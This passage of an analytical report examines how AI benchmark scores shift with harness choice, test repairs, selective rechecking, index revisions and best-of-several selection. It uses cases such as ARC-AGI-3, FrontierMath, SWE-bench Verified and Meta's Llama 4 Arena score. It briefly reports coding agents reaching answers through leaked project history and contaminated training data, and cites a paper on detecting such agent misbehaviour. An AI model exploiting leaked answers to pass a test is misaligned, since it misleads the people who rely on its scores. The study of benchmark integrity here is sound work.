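| Comparison | Astra | Other model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch table, Sol | 99.9% | 7.8% | Provider Adapter at high effort against Standard at max |
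| Like for like, Sol | 62.7% | 7.8% | Standard at max for both |
| Launch table, Opus 5 | 99.9% | 30.2% | Provider Adapter against Standard, both at high effort |
| Like for like, Opus 5 | 54.8% | 30.2% | Standard at high effort for both |

Under matching conditions, Astra still leads by a wide margin, but its score is eight times Sol's instead of nearly thirteen times. Its lead over Opus 5 shrinks more, from about 70 points to 25.

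OpenAI had less excuse than the journalists who copied the figures. Five weeks earlier, it had published an article arguing that Sol's 7.8% reflected the harness as much as the model. It then used that score as the baseline for Astra, without the settings it considered necessary for a fair test.

Comparing both models with the Provider Adapter would also be valid, but it requires a score for Sol on the semi-private games with those settings. If the settings raised Sol's 7.8% in the same proportion as they raised its score on the public games, Sol would score roughly 22%. That is only a guess, since the games differ, but it gives some idea of how much of the published gap came from the settings.

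Opus 5 can also score far higher with a different harness. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a blog post from the makers of the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, reports that score for Opus 5 across 25 games. Their harness gave the model a searchable log of the game and let it write and run code, and the model wrote 734 scripts. TNW reports that Nvidia built another harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. These results aren't comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because ARC Prize's Provider Adapter does not give Astra tools for running code. But they show that the 30.2% in OpenAI's table is far below what Opus 5 can score with a better memory and suitable tools.

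### A common harness or the vendor's own?

The main argument for a common harness is that it keeps one important condition the same for every model. If each vendor uses its own harness, a higher score may mean only that its engineers wrote better memory software. ARC Prize also wants to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human. It believes a system with that ability should be able to solve these games with a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down.

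But a common harness can favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so deleting it removes something they rely on. A model that puts more of its thinking into its visible replies would lose less. The comparison with people is also imperfect. ARC Prize says its scoring method tries to give humans and AI systems the same test, but no human tester forgot their reasoning after every move. However, the models could consult a written record of earlier grids, which the testers lacked.

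The vendor's own harness has the advantage of being closer to what customers use. Someone who gives Astra a long job in Codex gets retained reasoning and compaction automatically, so 62.7% would probably understate how well the product handles a long series of unfamiliar steps. Developers who still use OpenAI's older API may not get those features, so OpenAI recommends that they switch. But a vendor's harness is harder for outsiders to examine. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's API carries between turns, so its replays show less of how the model reached each decision.

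The more useful score therefore depends on the decision. Someone asking whether Astra is a better model than Sol should compare their Standard scores. The Provider Adapter scores matter more when deciding whether to build a product on Astra, ideally alongside equivalent scores for its competitors.

In September, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result and label the harness used for each, a rule now in its testing policy. This is sensible, but the labels only help if they appear wherever the scores do. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table for all three ARC-AGI benchmarks, has a single ARC-AGI-3 column. In November it listed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming a harness beside the scores. A reader who compared any of these with Astra's 62.7% could easily repeat the launch-week mistake.

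### Anthropic's modified benchmarks

Anthropic also reports scores from modified versions of standard tests. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes changes to the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic used the benchmark authors' August 2026 version, added their later repairs, and made further fixes to the task set-up and grading scripts, which it reported to them. Opus 5 scored 75.4% with partial credit on this version.

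OpenAI's launch table gives Opus 5 only 70.2%. According to its footnote, the Claude score comes from the official settings, without Anthropic's modified tasks and grading, and the table covers only tasks that work without internet access. Astra's 72.6% falls between that score and Anthropic's higher one, so Opus 5 ranks above or below Astra depending on which figure a reader uses. OpenAI's comparison is the closer match because both of its scores are for the same offline subset. Anthropic's score may still be right, since repairing a faulty task can give a more accurate measure of ability, but Anthropic warns that its results are not directly comparable with those on earlier releases.

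On BenchCAD, which tests whether a model can write code to recreate a mechanical part from pictures, Anthropic made three changes. It corrected an error in the prompt that had mixed up all four camera positions. It changed the grader to accept a valid way of describing shapes that had caused errors, a problem Anthropic had noticed with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. And it graded the last block of code in an answer instead of the first. The benchmark's own repository has since adopted the first two changes, which suggests that they were real fixes, and the second could also have helped a competitor.

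OpenAI copied Anthropic's BenchCAD scores into its launch table and disclosed the three modifications in a footnote. In that table, Fable 5.1 scores 84.3%, one point more than Sol. But Anthropic tested its models on a random sample of 1,000 parts, while Sol's score covers all 17,900. Anthropic says the sample usually gives a result within one point of the full set, so sampling alone could account for Fable 5.1's lead. Astra's 95.9% is too far ahead for the sampling to matter much.

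Even a careful vendor can lose track of which version of a test it ran. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the card described a BenchCAD grading change that had not yet been applied in the runs behind the published scores.

Other scores in the Fable 5.1 card differ from outside results for equally ordinary reasons. On HealthBench Professional, Anthropic reports 62.1% for Fable 5.1, adjusted for answer length, while OpenAI's table has 58.1%. Anthropic graded the answers with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.4, so the gap may partly reflect how strictly each model grades. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use in office and business software, Anthropic reports 74.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 71.6% on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard's harness produced no output in 8 of the 324 attempts, and its operators counted those as failures.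 Anthropic says that without those attempts, the two scores would agree to within the normal variation between runs.

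## When is a revised score a correction, and when does it mislead?

A revised score can be more accurate and still make a comparison table less fair. Suppose two models are equally good and a faulty test lowers both their scores by three points. If a vendor corrects only its own model's score, the table shows a three-point lead that doesn't exist, even though the corrected score is right. The effect of a revision therefore depends on what changed and on whether the other models' scores were revised in the same way.

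### Kinds of revision

| What changed | Comparison with the model's earlier score | Comparison with rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error | The wrong figure never measured anything, so nothing is lost | Becomes valid |
| A rerun under the same conditions | Any difference is chance, and the average of the runs is better than either | Unfair if only one model gets another try |
| A setting, such as the harness or time limit | Mixes the model with the setting | Valid only if rivals had an equivalent setting |
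| The metric or the grader | The scale may differ, but testers can often regrade stored answers | Valid once every model's answers go through the new rule |
| Repaired test questions | Invalid until the tester scores the old model again | Invalid until the tester scores the rivals again |
| A dropped or replaced benchmark | No longer possible | The ranking can change because other skills now count |

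In practice, the kinds of revision overlap. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but eight different problems (17%) across both. A vendor that replaced the 13% with the 17% would be changing the metric from success on one attempt to success on either of two, even if it called the new score the result of a rerun. The new score would be comparable only with those of rivals that also had two attempts.

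Changing a test setting can be fair if the change applies to every model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests many companies' models, used to give programs 60 seconds to run when it graded the coding benchmark SciCode. In September 2026 it raised the limit to 300 seconds because correct but slow code was failing, and it regraded the benchmark under a new version number.

A large change in a score can come from a change of metric alone, with no change in the model's performance. Artificial Analysis rates models on some office tasks with Elo scores, which it calculates from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so the tester has to fix one point on the scale. On its GDPval-AA benchmark, Artificial Analysis set human experts at 1000 in June, then in September set one DeepSeek model at 1600 instead. This kind of change could move a model's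 rating by hundreds of points even if the model took part in no new comparisons.

### Can rescoring alone change a ranking?

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, scored the same model outputs under different rules. The outputs came from systems that extract relationships from documents, such as who works for which company. For each system, they measured the gap between its score on relationships within one sentence and its score on those that span several sentences. Researchers in the field often cite a narrow gap as a sign of ability.

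In 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems, the order of the pair flipped 13 times. Ten flips came from the choice between a fixed 50% confidence cut-off for reporting a relationship and a separate cut-off for each system. The other three came from switching to a corrected answer key, and none came from changing the scoring formula. In the best-supported answer-key flip, one system's gap was 0.031 larger than the other's under the old key and 0.005 smaller under the new one. The 0.005 difference could be due to chance, so the new key removed the original difference but did not clearly reverse it.

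Lu and colleagues also proved two results that apply more widely. If a revision only renames the categories, in both the answer key and the outputs, then ordinary accuracy can't change. And a ranking can't flip if

lead before the revision > shift in A's score + shift in B's score,

where both shifts count as positive whatever their direction. A five-point lead is safe from a revision that moves each model by two points, but a three-point lead may not be. When both scores move the same way, the lead is safer than the rule suggests, because only the difference between the shifts matters.

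The count of 13 flips is weaker evidence than the proofs. Lu and colleagues filed their analysis plan in October 2026 but label the count exploratory, and many of the checks reuse the same systems. They also used retrained copies of published systems, which scored 3.6 to 10 points below the originals. We can't tell from their figures how often a revision would reorder a launch table for chatbots, though the rule about leads implies that the concern is with rows whose scores are close.

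### Four tests of a fair revision

An error that affects two models equally cancels out when a reader subtracts one score from the other. A fair revision keeps it that way, and gives outsiders enough information to check. That suggests four tests:

1. The tester rescores every model in the same way.
2. The reason for the change does not depend on who gains. The tester would have made the same change if it had helped the other side.
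3. The old value stays visible, so that readers can see which way the score moved and make sense of earlier articles that quote it.
4. The tester dates and explains the change, so that readers can tell which version a quoted score belongs to.

A revised table is fair if it treats all models equally and the reason for the change is neutral. Making the changes visible and dating them doesn't make the table fairer, but outsiders can rarely judge its fairness otherwise. OpenAI's changes to the Astra launch table mostly fail on both counts. A typing error can be corrected without rescoring, although whoever finds one should probably check the rest of the row.

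### The FrontierMath repair

Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath does well on all four. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores once people had checked the flags. On 12 June it released the repaired version and reported that 42% of the original 350 problems were faulty. It had corrected 135 and removed 12.

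A wrong answer key penalises models that solve the problem correctly, so repairs like this should mostly raise scores, especially for the strongest models. The ranking need not change much, because the same faulty keys penalised every model, but the scores could change a lot. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, and if all 19 had wrong answers, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. A score from before the repair is therefore not a valid baseline for Astra's 97.6%.

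Epoch AI's changelog gives the date and the number of problems affected in each tier. The old results remain online under the title *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for current ones.

The main doubt is whether the revision was neutral, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for testing in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. But the review covered the whole benchmark, not just the problems that OpenAI's models had failed, and Epoch AI announced it a month before publishing new scores. When AI is used to find the errors, a model is most likely to flag an answer key that disagrees with its own answer, which could favour that model and related ones. Human review of each flag is the obvious protection, and Epoch AI waited for it before publishing the new scores.

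### IQuest-Coder's lower score

Vendors sometimes correct a score downwards. IQuestLab first reported that its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, then reran the test in January 2026 and published 76.2%. The earlier figure comes from a blog post, aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, but there is a stronger source for the cause. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on detecting misbehaviour by AI agents, reports that IQuestLab had used outdated test environments that exposed each project's later history, including the fixes the model was supposed to write. The paper's monitoring tool searched for the problem in runs by IQuest-Coder and four other models. The tell-tale commands made up only 2% of all actions, so a quick look at a few runs could easily miss them.

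The correction lowered IQuest-Coder's score from 81.4% to 76.2%, moving it from ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) to just behind it. IQuestLab's reason for the change was neutral, since the new score was worse for the company and rerunning the test in the official environment made the result more comparable with its rivals' scores. IQuestLab documented the change less well. The project's GitHub description, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, later listed 76.2% without mentioning 81.4%, so a reader who remembered the first figure would have had to look elsewhere for the reason.

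### A new index four days after a launch

Timing can make even a well-documented revision look suspicious. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index, which the press often uses to rank models. On Friday 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights on 4 November, which would let anyone download and run it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model scored 55 on the index and ranked fourth, only three points behind the leader.

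The following Tuesday, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, twelve points behind the leader. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Kimi had fallen to ninth place. A day later, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and advertised that the model ranked first on the new version.

Artificial Analysis replaced much of the index. Two new benchmarks, for coding and scientific research, make up 30% of the weight, revised versions of older ones make up 35%, and unchanged tests make up the remaining 35%. It also increased the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60%, which makes it harder for vendors to train on them.

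These reasons appear neutral, and the timing was probably a coincidence. The coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, came out on the same day as the new index, and Artificial Analysis had already run many models three times on each of its 132 tasks. That work must have started well before the announcement, and probably before Kimi's launch. Artificial Analysis also kept Terminal-Bench 4.0 at its full 10% weight, although Kimi leads that test.

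Pearl linked the move to private tests with the fight against benchmaxxing, but the results don't fit very well with the idea that Kimi's earlier score was raised by questions it had seen in training. The gap between Kimi and the leading models is widest on Terminal-Bench-Science, at 34% against 63%, and on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, at 37% against 68%. Both are in the 40% of the index that is not private. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believes that American models are stronger in mathematics and science because Chinese labs have not prioritized these areas. His explanation fits the results better, though a new public test has also had less time to leak into training data than an old one.

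The index's move from version 4.0 to version 4.1 in June had already lowered open models' scores more than closed models' scores. The table compares April scores from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) with June scores from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Model | April, version 4.0 | June, version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 43 | −11 |
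| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (open) | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 52 | 44 | −8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook Kimi K2.6 although neither model had changed. Kimi had led by two points, but its score fell three points more than DeepSeek's.

Comparing scores from different versions of an index can make an improvement look like a decline. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave that model 57 points. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October, but the index had changed several times in between. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*, reports that K3.1 Pro gained 11 points on its predecessor, which puts K3 at 44 on the October version.

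Dropping easy questions can also exaggerate differences between models. Artificial Analysis now counts only 40 of the 70 questions in its physics benchmark, CritPt. It dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This multiplies the gap between any two of those seven models by 70/40, or 1.75, so a four-point lead becomes a seven-point lead. Their order can't change, because they all had full marks on the dropped questions. Removing questions that no longer distinguish between models is sensible, but a wider gap on the new version doesn't mean that the models' abilities differ more than before.

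Artificial Analysis mostly treats models equally, since it runs the tests itself and applies the same weights to every model. A small exception is its office-work benchmark, AA-Briefcase, where it freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model. It also publishes a history of the index back to January 2024, with reasons for many of the changes. But the history gives most dates only by month, and five versions were in use during September 2026, so a score described as "from September" could belong to any of them. Google's announcement did at least name version 5.0 beside its score.

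### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A vendor can also stop reporting a benchmark. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, which regularly appeared in launch tables and whose 500 tasks OpenAI had helped select in 2024. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026).

OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Most of these had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description omits. If nobody could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published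 score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. When prompted, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of specific fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by using knowledge of a later version of the software.

A company could have a selfish reason to retire a benchmark, such as falling behind on it. Here, though, the published evidence counts against OpenAI's own model as well as its rivals', and Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI dated and explained its decision and left the old scores in its earlier announcements. However, readers can no longer use the benchmark to compare OpenAI's newer models with those of vendors that kept reporting it, as Anthropic did for Claude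 Opus 4.7.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding less contamination there. But switching to Pro exchanges one set of faults for another, because a project's history can reveal later changes to the code, a weakness much like the one that inflated IQuest-Coder's score. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), researchers told four Qwen models to study each project's history before editing. Qwen3-Coder Next gained 21 points. Removing information about later changes from the history lowered all four models' scores. Ordinary instructions don't push a model to look there, so this is a stress test rather than an estimate of how much published scores are inflated.

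### How honest corrections can bias a table

OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had often failed. Such an audit can find tests that reject correct work, but rarely tests that accept incorrect work. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already searched for the second fault by generating extra tests for SWE-bench, and found 345 incorrect repairs that the original tests had passed. Correcting these changed 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and altered 11 rankings. If OpenAI had fixed only the faults it found, each correction would have been right, but scores would have risen while the undeserved passes remained.

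One-sided checking is more misleading when it differs between models. Suppose each score in a table has an error of −3, 0 or +3 points, all equally likely. The errors average zero, so the table is noisy but fair. Suppose the vendor then rechecks its own model's disappointing results and corrects every −3. Its remaining errors are 0, 0 and +3, which average +1. If it also rechecks a rival's surprisingly good results and corrects every +3, the rival's remaining errors are −3, 0 and 0, which average −1. Every correction is accurate, but the vendor has gained an average of two points on its rival.

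The effect on rankings is even stronger. If the two models are equally good and their errors are independent, each should lead in three of the nine rows, and they should tie in the other three. After these corrections, the vendor's model leads in five rows and ties in the other four.

If errors follow a bell curve, correcting all of a model's negative errors raises its average score by about 0.4 times their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that is again about one point. Real checks would have a smaller effect, because a vendor can't see the errors directly and will miss some.

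Vendors can correct scores selectively without intending to. Engineers look for mistakes when a result surprises them, and a low score for a model they have spent months improving is more surprising than a high one. OpenAI investigated its low ARC-AGI-3 score and found a real problem with the harness, but it probably would not have put the same effort into checking a flattering score. Checks can also favor a competitor, as when OpenAI raised two of Anthropic's HealthBench scores on Astra's launch day.

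A vendor can publish a sound reason for every correction and still mislead readers if it rechecks only the scores where a correction would help it. To avoid this, it has to choose what to recheck without considering who would benefit. It could recheck every row, a random sample, or any score, for any model in the table, that is above or below expectations by more than a set amount.

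## How much does choosing after seeing the results inflate a score?

Post hoc selection means seeing the results before choosing which run, setting, metric or benchmark to report. A vendor that rechecks only its disappointing scores is practising a mild form of it. Such selection tends to raise the published score even when every run was sound. The size of the increase depends mainly on how many results the vendor could choose from and how much they varied by chance.

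Psychologists and statisticians described the problem long before AI companies published launch tables. In 1998 the social psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") for presenting an idea suggested by the data as if the researcher had held it from the start. A vendor does something similar if it decides a coding benchmark matters most after seeing that its model leads on it. Medical researchers use a related term, outcome switching, for reporting a different measure from the one planned for a trial.

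Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that this can happen even when an honest researcher analyses the data only once. The researcher may make a sensible decision at each step, but would have made other sensible decisions if the data had looked different.

Engineers who rerun a test only when its score disappoints them report scores that are too high on average, even if they publish the second score whatever it is. If they expected the model's true score, the excess is 0.4 standard errors, the same as from correcting every error that lowers a score.

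Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. If a vendor compares its model with an equally good one on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that its model will lead by a statistically significant margin on at least one of them (using a one-sided test at the 5% level).

### The best of several tries

The inflation is larger when a vendor runs a test several times and reports the highest score. If the tries are independent and equally good, and their errors follow a bell curve, the best one exceeds the true score by these amounts on average:

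| Number of tries | Excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |

The first few extra tries matter most. A second try adds 0.56 standard errors, more than the eleventh through twenty-seventh tries add combined. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the best of several scores is higher on average than a single score whenever scores vary at all. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all k independent scores do is F(x) to the power k. That is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a typical one.

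In practice the tries are rarely independent, since the vendor usually puts the same questions to similar models. Suppose any two tries have a correlation of r. The error of try i is then

error = s × (√r × F + √(1 − r) × eᵢ),

where s is the standard error, F is luck that all the tries share, and eᵢ is luck that belongs to one try. Choosing the highest score can only select a high eᵢ, because F is the same for every try. The figures in the table therefore shrink by a factor of √(1 − r). With a standard error of 2 points, the best of ten tries is too high by 3.1 points if r is 0 and by 1.5 points if r is 0.75. Even a correlation that sounds high leaves half the inflation in place.

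When a vendor reruns one model on the same tasks, r is the share of the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. That share is a third in Miller's worked example, so the best of ten runs would exceed the true score by about 1.26 standard errors instead of 1.54. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Publishing only the best run would have raised the reported score above the average by roughly half that difference, or 1 to 3 points.

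OpenAI states under its Astra launch table that it reports "the maximum at any effort", which is a selection of this type. If Astra's six effort levels were equally good on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and each score had the error of 1.6 to 2 points that Anthropic estimates for its own runs, reporting the highest score would add 2.0 to 2.5 points on average. That is about as much as Astra's 2.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1.

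The real effect is probably smaller. Effort levels usually differ in ability, so the level with the highest score is often really better, and customers can choose it too. The rule is also less of a problem when a vendor applies it to every model in the table. A vendor could remove the inflation caused by luck by choosing the effort level from one set of runs and publishing the score from a fresh set.

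### Meta and Llama 4

The best-known case of choosing among private results involves Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale, where a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests. LMArena let vendors test unreleased models under invented names and published results only for models the vendors went on to release.

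Singh and colleagues found out who was using this option by asking the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. They did this in most of the 5,864 contests they collected between January and March 2025. Based on the answers, they counted 27 Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the company's Llama 4 release, compared with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Another 16 Meta models were on a separate leaderboard for images.

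Models can be wrong about who made them, and two of the 27 named Meta only once, but most named it at least ten times. LMArena's published reply did not dispute the count of 27. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a smaller vendor with its own models in the Arena.

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the Maverick model with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in launch text that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. That score placed the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The downloadable Maverick was a different model. The experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, which The Decoder (2025) took as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the benchmark.

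LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. Meta answered that it tries out many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the score belonged to a different model from the one it offered.

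Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the 27 private models, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say whether the score of 1417 was the highest among them or how many of the models were serious candidates.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) count this as admitted manipulation. It is better described as an insider's account, since LeCun was leaving to start a company and was critical of Meta's AI operation in general. But it fits the Maverick case, in which Meta advertised an Arena score from a model that people could not download.

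Choosing a different model for each benchmark inflates the scores in a table much more than choosing one model for the whole table. Suppose a vendor has five equally good checkpoints and ten independent benchmarks, each with a standard error of 2 points. If it picks the checkpoint with the best average, that average will be about 0.7 points too high, because luck on the ten benchmarks largely cancels out. If it picks the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, the scores will be 2.3 points too high on average, and no customer can get a model that has all ten.

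Meta seems to have lost some trust over the episode. When the company launched its next model, Muse Spark, a year later, Fortune (2026) reported that the model was competitive if its scores held up under independent testing, and reminded readers that Meta had been caught manipulating results before.

### How much did private testing help?

Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage of submitting many variants, but gave two inconsistent estimates. In their summary of findings, 10 variants raise the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, 20 variants raise it by about 50. By the arithmetic above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first estimate and 27 for the second.

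LMArena complained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Variants' scores differ partly by chance and partly because some variants really are better at winning votes. LMArena's estimate includes only the differences due to chance. For those, the formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives a standard error of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. They calculate that the best of 50 identical variants would gain 17.7 points, but their approximation overestimates the gain. The exact average for 50 tries is 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11.

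Real differences between variants can add much more. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 50 would then score about 47 points above the average variant. The share of this gain that is due to luck equals the share of the total variance that is due to luck:

6.3² / (6.3² + 20²) = 9%.

So about 4 of the 47 points would be luck, and the other 43 would remain however many people voted.

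*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, argues that these 43 points are not a problem, because helping a vendor find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if the vendor then releases that model. But a variant can win more Arena votes without being better at much else, and a rival that submits only one model has no variants to choose from.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is roughly what chance would produce and, as LMArena objected, the confidence intervals of about 20 points either side overlap. A vendor could still have gained by keeping the 1069 and withdrawing the 1052. The researchers also entered two versions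 of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Luck affects an Arena score less as new votes arrive. After the dispute, LMArena promised that if a vendor had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected another 2,000 votes after release. A launch table gets no new data, so if a vendor publishes its luckiest run, the score stays inflated until somebody runs the test again.

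### How many hidden tries can a lead survive?

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a vendor tried, so they cannot know how much to subtract from its score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026), Yang and Chen instead ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They compare their method to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's 1979 "file drawer" calculation of how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a finding.

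Their model splits the score of variant v into its true ability and three kinds of luck:

score = μᵥ + √ρ_b × Z + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) × F + √(1 − ρ_w) × εᵥ.

Scores are in units of their standard error. Z is how hard the questions happen to be, which affects every model. F is luck shared by all of one vendor's variants, and εᵥ is variant v's own luck. The correlation between two variants' scores is ρ_w, and the correlation between a variant's score and the rival model's is ρ_b. The rival's score includes the same Z and its own luck, so Z cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

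Yang and Chen then take the case most likely to produce a false lead, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best of k variants leads by more than m is

p(k) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w))ᵏ].

G is the luck shared by all the variants' leads, including the rival's luck. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a given G, the term with Φ is the chance that one variant's lead stays below m, and its kth power is the chance that all of them do. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one lead exceeds m.

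The sensitivity curve follows directly:

k̄(ρ) = the largest k for which p(k) ≤ 0.05, if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least ρ.

For instance, if the curve's value is 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead is still convincing after 17 hidden variants that are at least that correlated, but not after 27. The curve does not estimate how many hidden variants there actually were.

Yang and Chen use Meta's 27 variants as a reference point. The table shows how large a lead has to be, in standard errors of the lead, when a vendor picks the best of 27 variants and the correlation with the rival is 0.5.

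| Correlation between variants | Lead needed | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |

With only one variant, a lead of 1.645 standard errors would be enough to pass the test. Having 27 related variants increases the required lead by the same amount as having 5 to 19 independent ones would. A test that ignores hidden selection is therefore too lenient, but correcting for 27 independent tries would make it too strict.

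Astra's four-problem lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath is about 1.7 standard errors by the rough formula used earlier. If OpenAI had picked the better of two variants, then by the same arithmetic the lead would no longer be statistically significant, unless the variants were nearly identical. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

The correlation is hard to estimate even with all the data. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. The variants' answers had a correlation of about 0.90 across all the individual questions, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gives both benchmarks equal weight, but GSM8K has 1,319 questions to MMLU's 14,042, so it is much noisier and accounts for 91% of the chance variation. The variants also agree less on GSM8K.

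Under the √(1 − r) rule, choosing the best of several tries inflates a score more than twice as much at a correlation of 0.46 as at 0.90. But when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as randomly drawn, rather than its individual questions, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92. The estimated inflation therefore depends on whether one assumes the test could have had different questions or different subjects.

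They also applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Of 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another provider, 391 had a lead too small to rule out chance, even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

Only the top three models' leads passed the basic test, and the third-placed model's lead would fail if its maker had tried three or more variants. After allowing for errors in their estimates of the standard error and of the correlation with the rival, Yang and Chen find that the top model's lead would hold with 8 hidden variants if they all had correlations of at least 0.56, and with 30 if they had correlations of at least 0.86. In a stricter test, which also let the variants differ in how noisy their scores were and how closely those scores correlated with the rival's, the lead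 failed at 27 variants even with correlations of 0.86.

Neighbours in a ranking of 395 models are bound to be close, so the figure of 391 is mainly a reason not to read such a ranking place by place. Yang and Chen have no evidence of private testing on that leaderboard. Their guarantee covers only a set of variants that the vendor fixed in advance, so a vendor that keeps training new variants in response to its benchmark results could gain more than the curve allows for.

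### Choosing the metric

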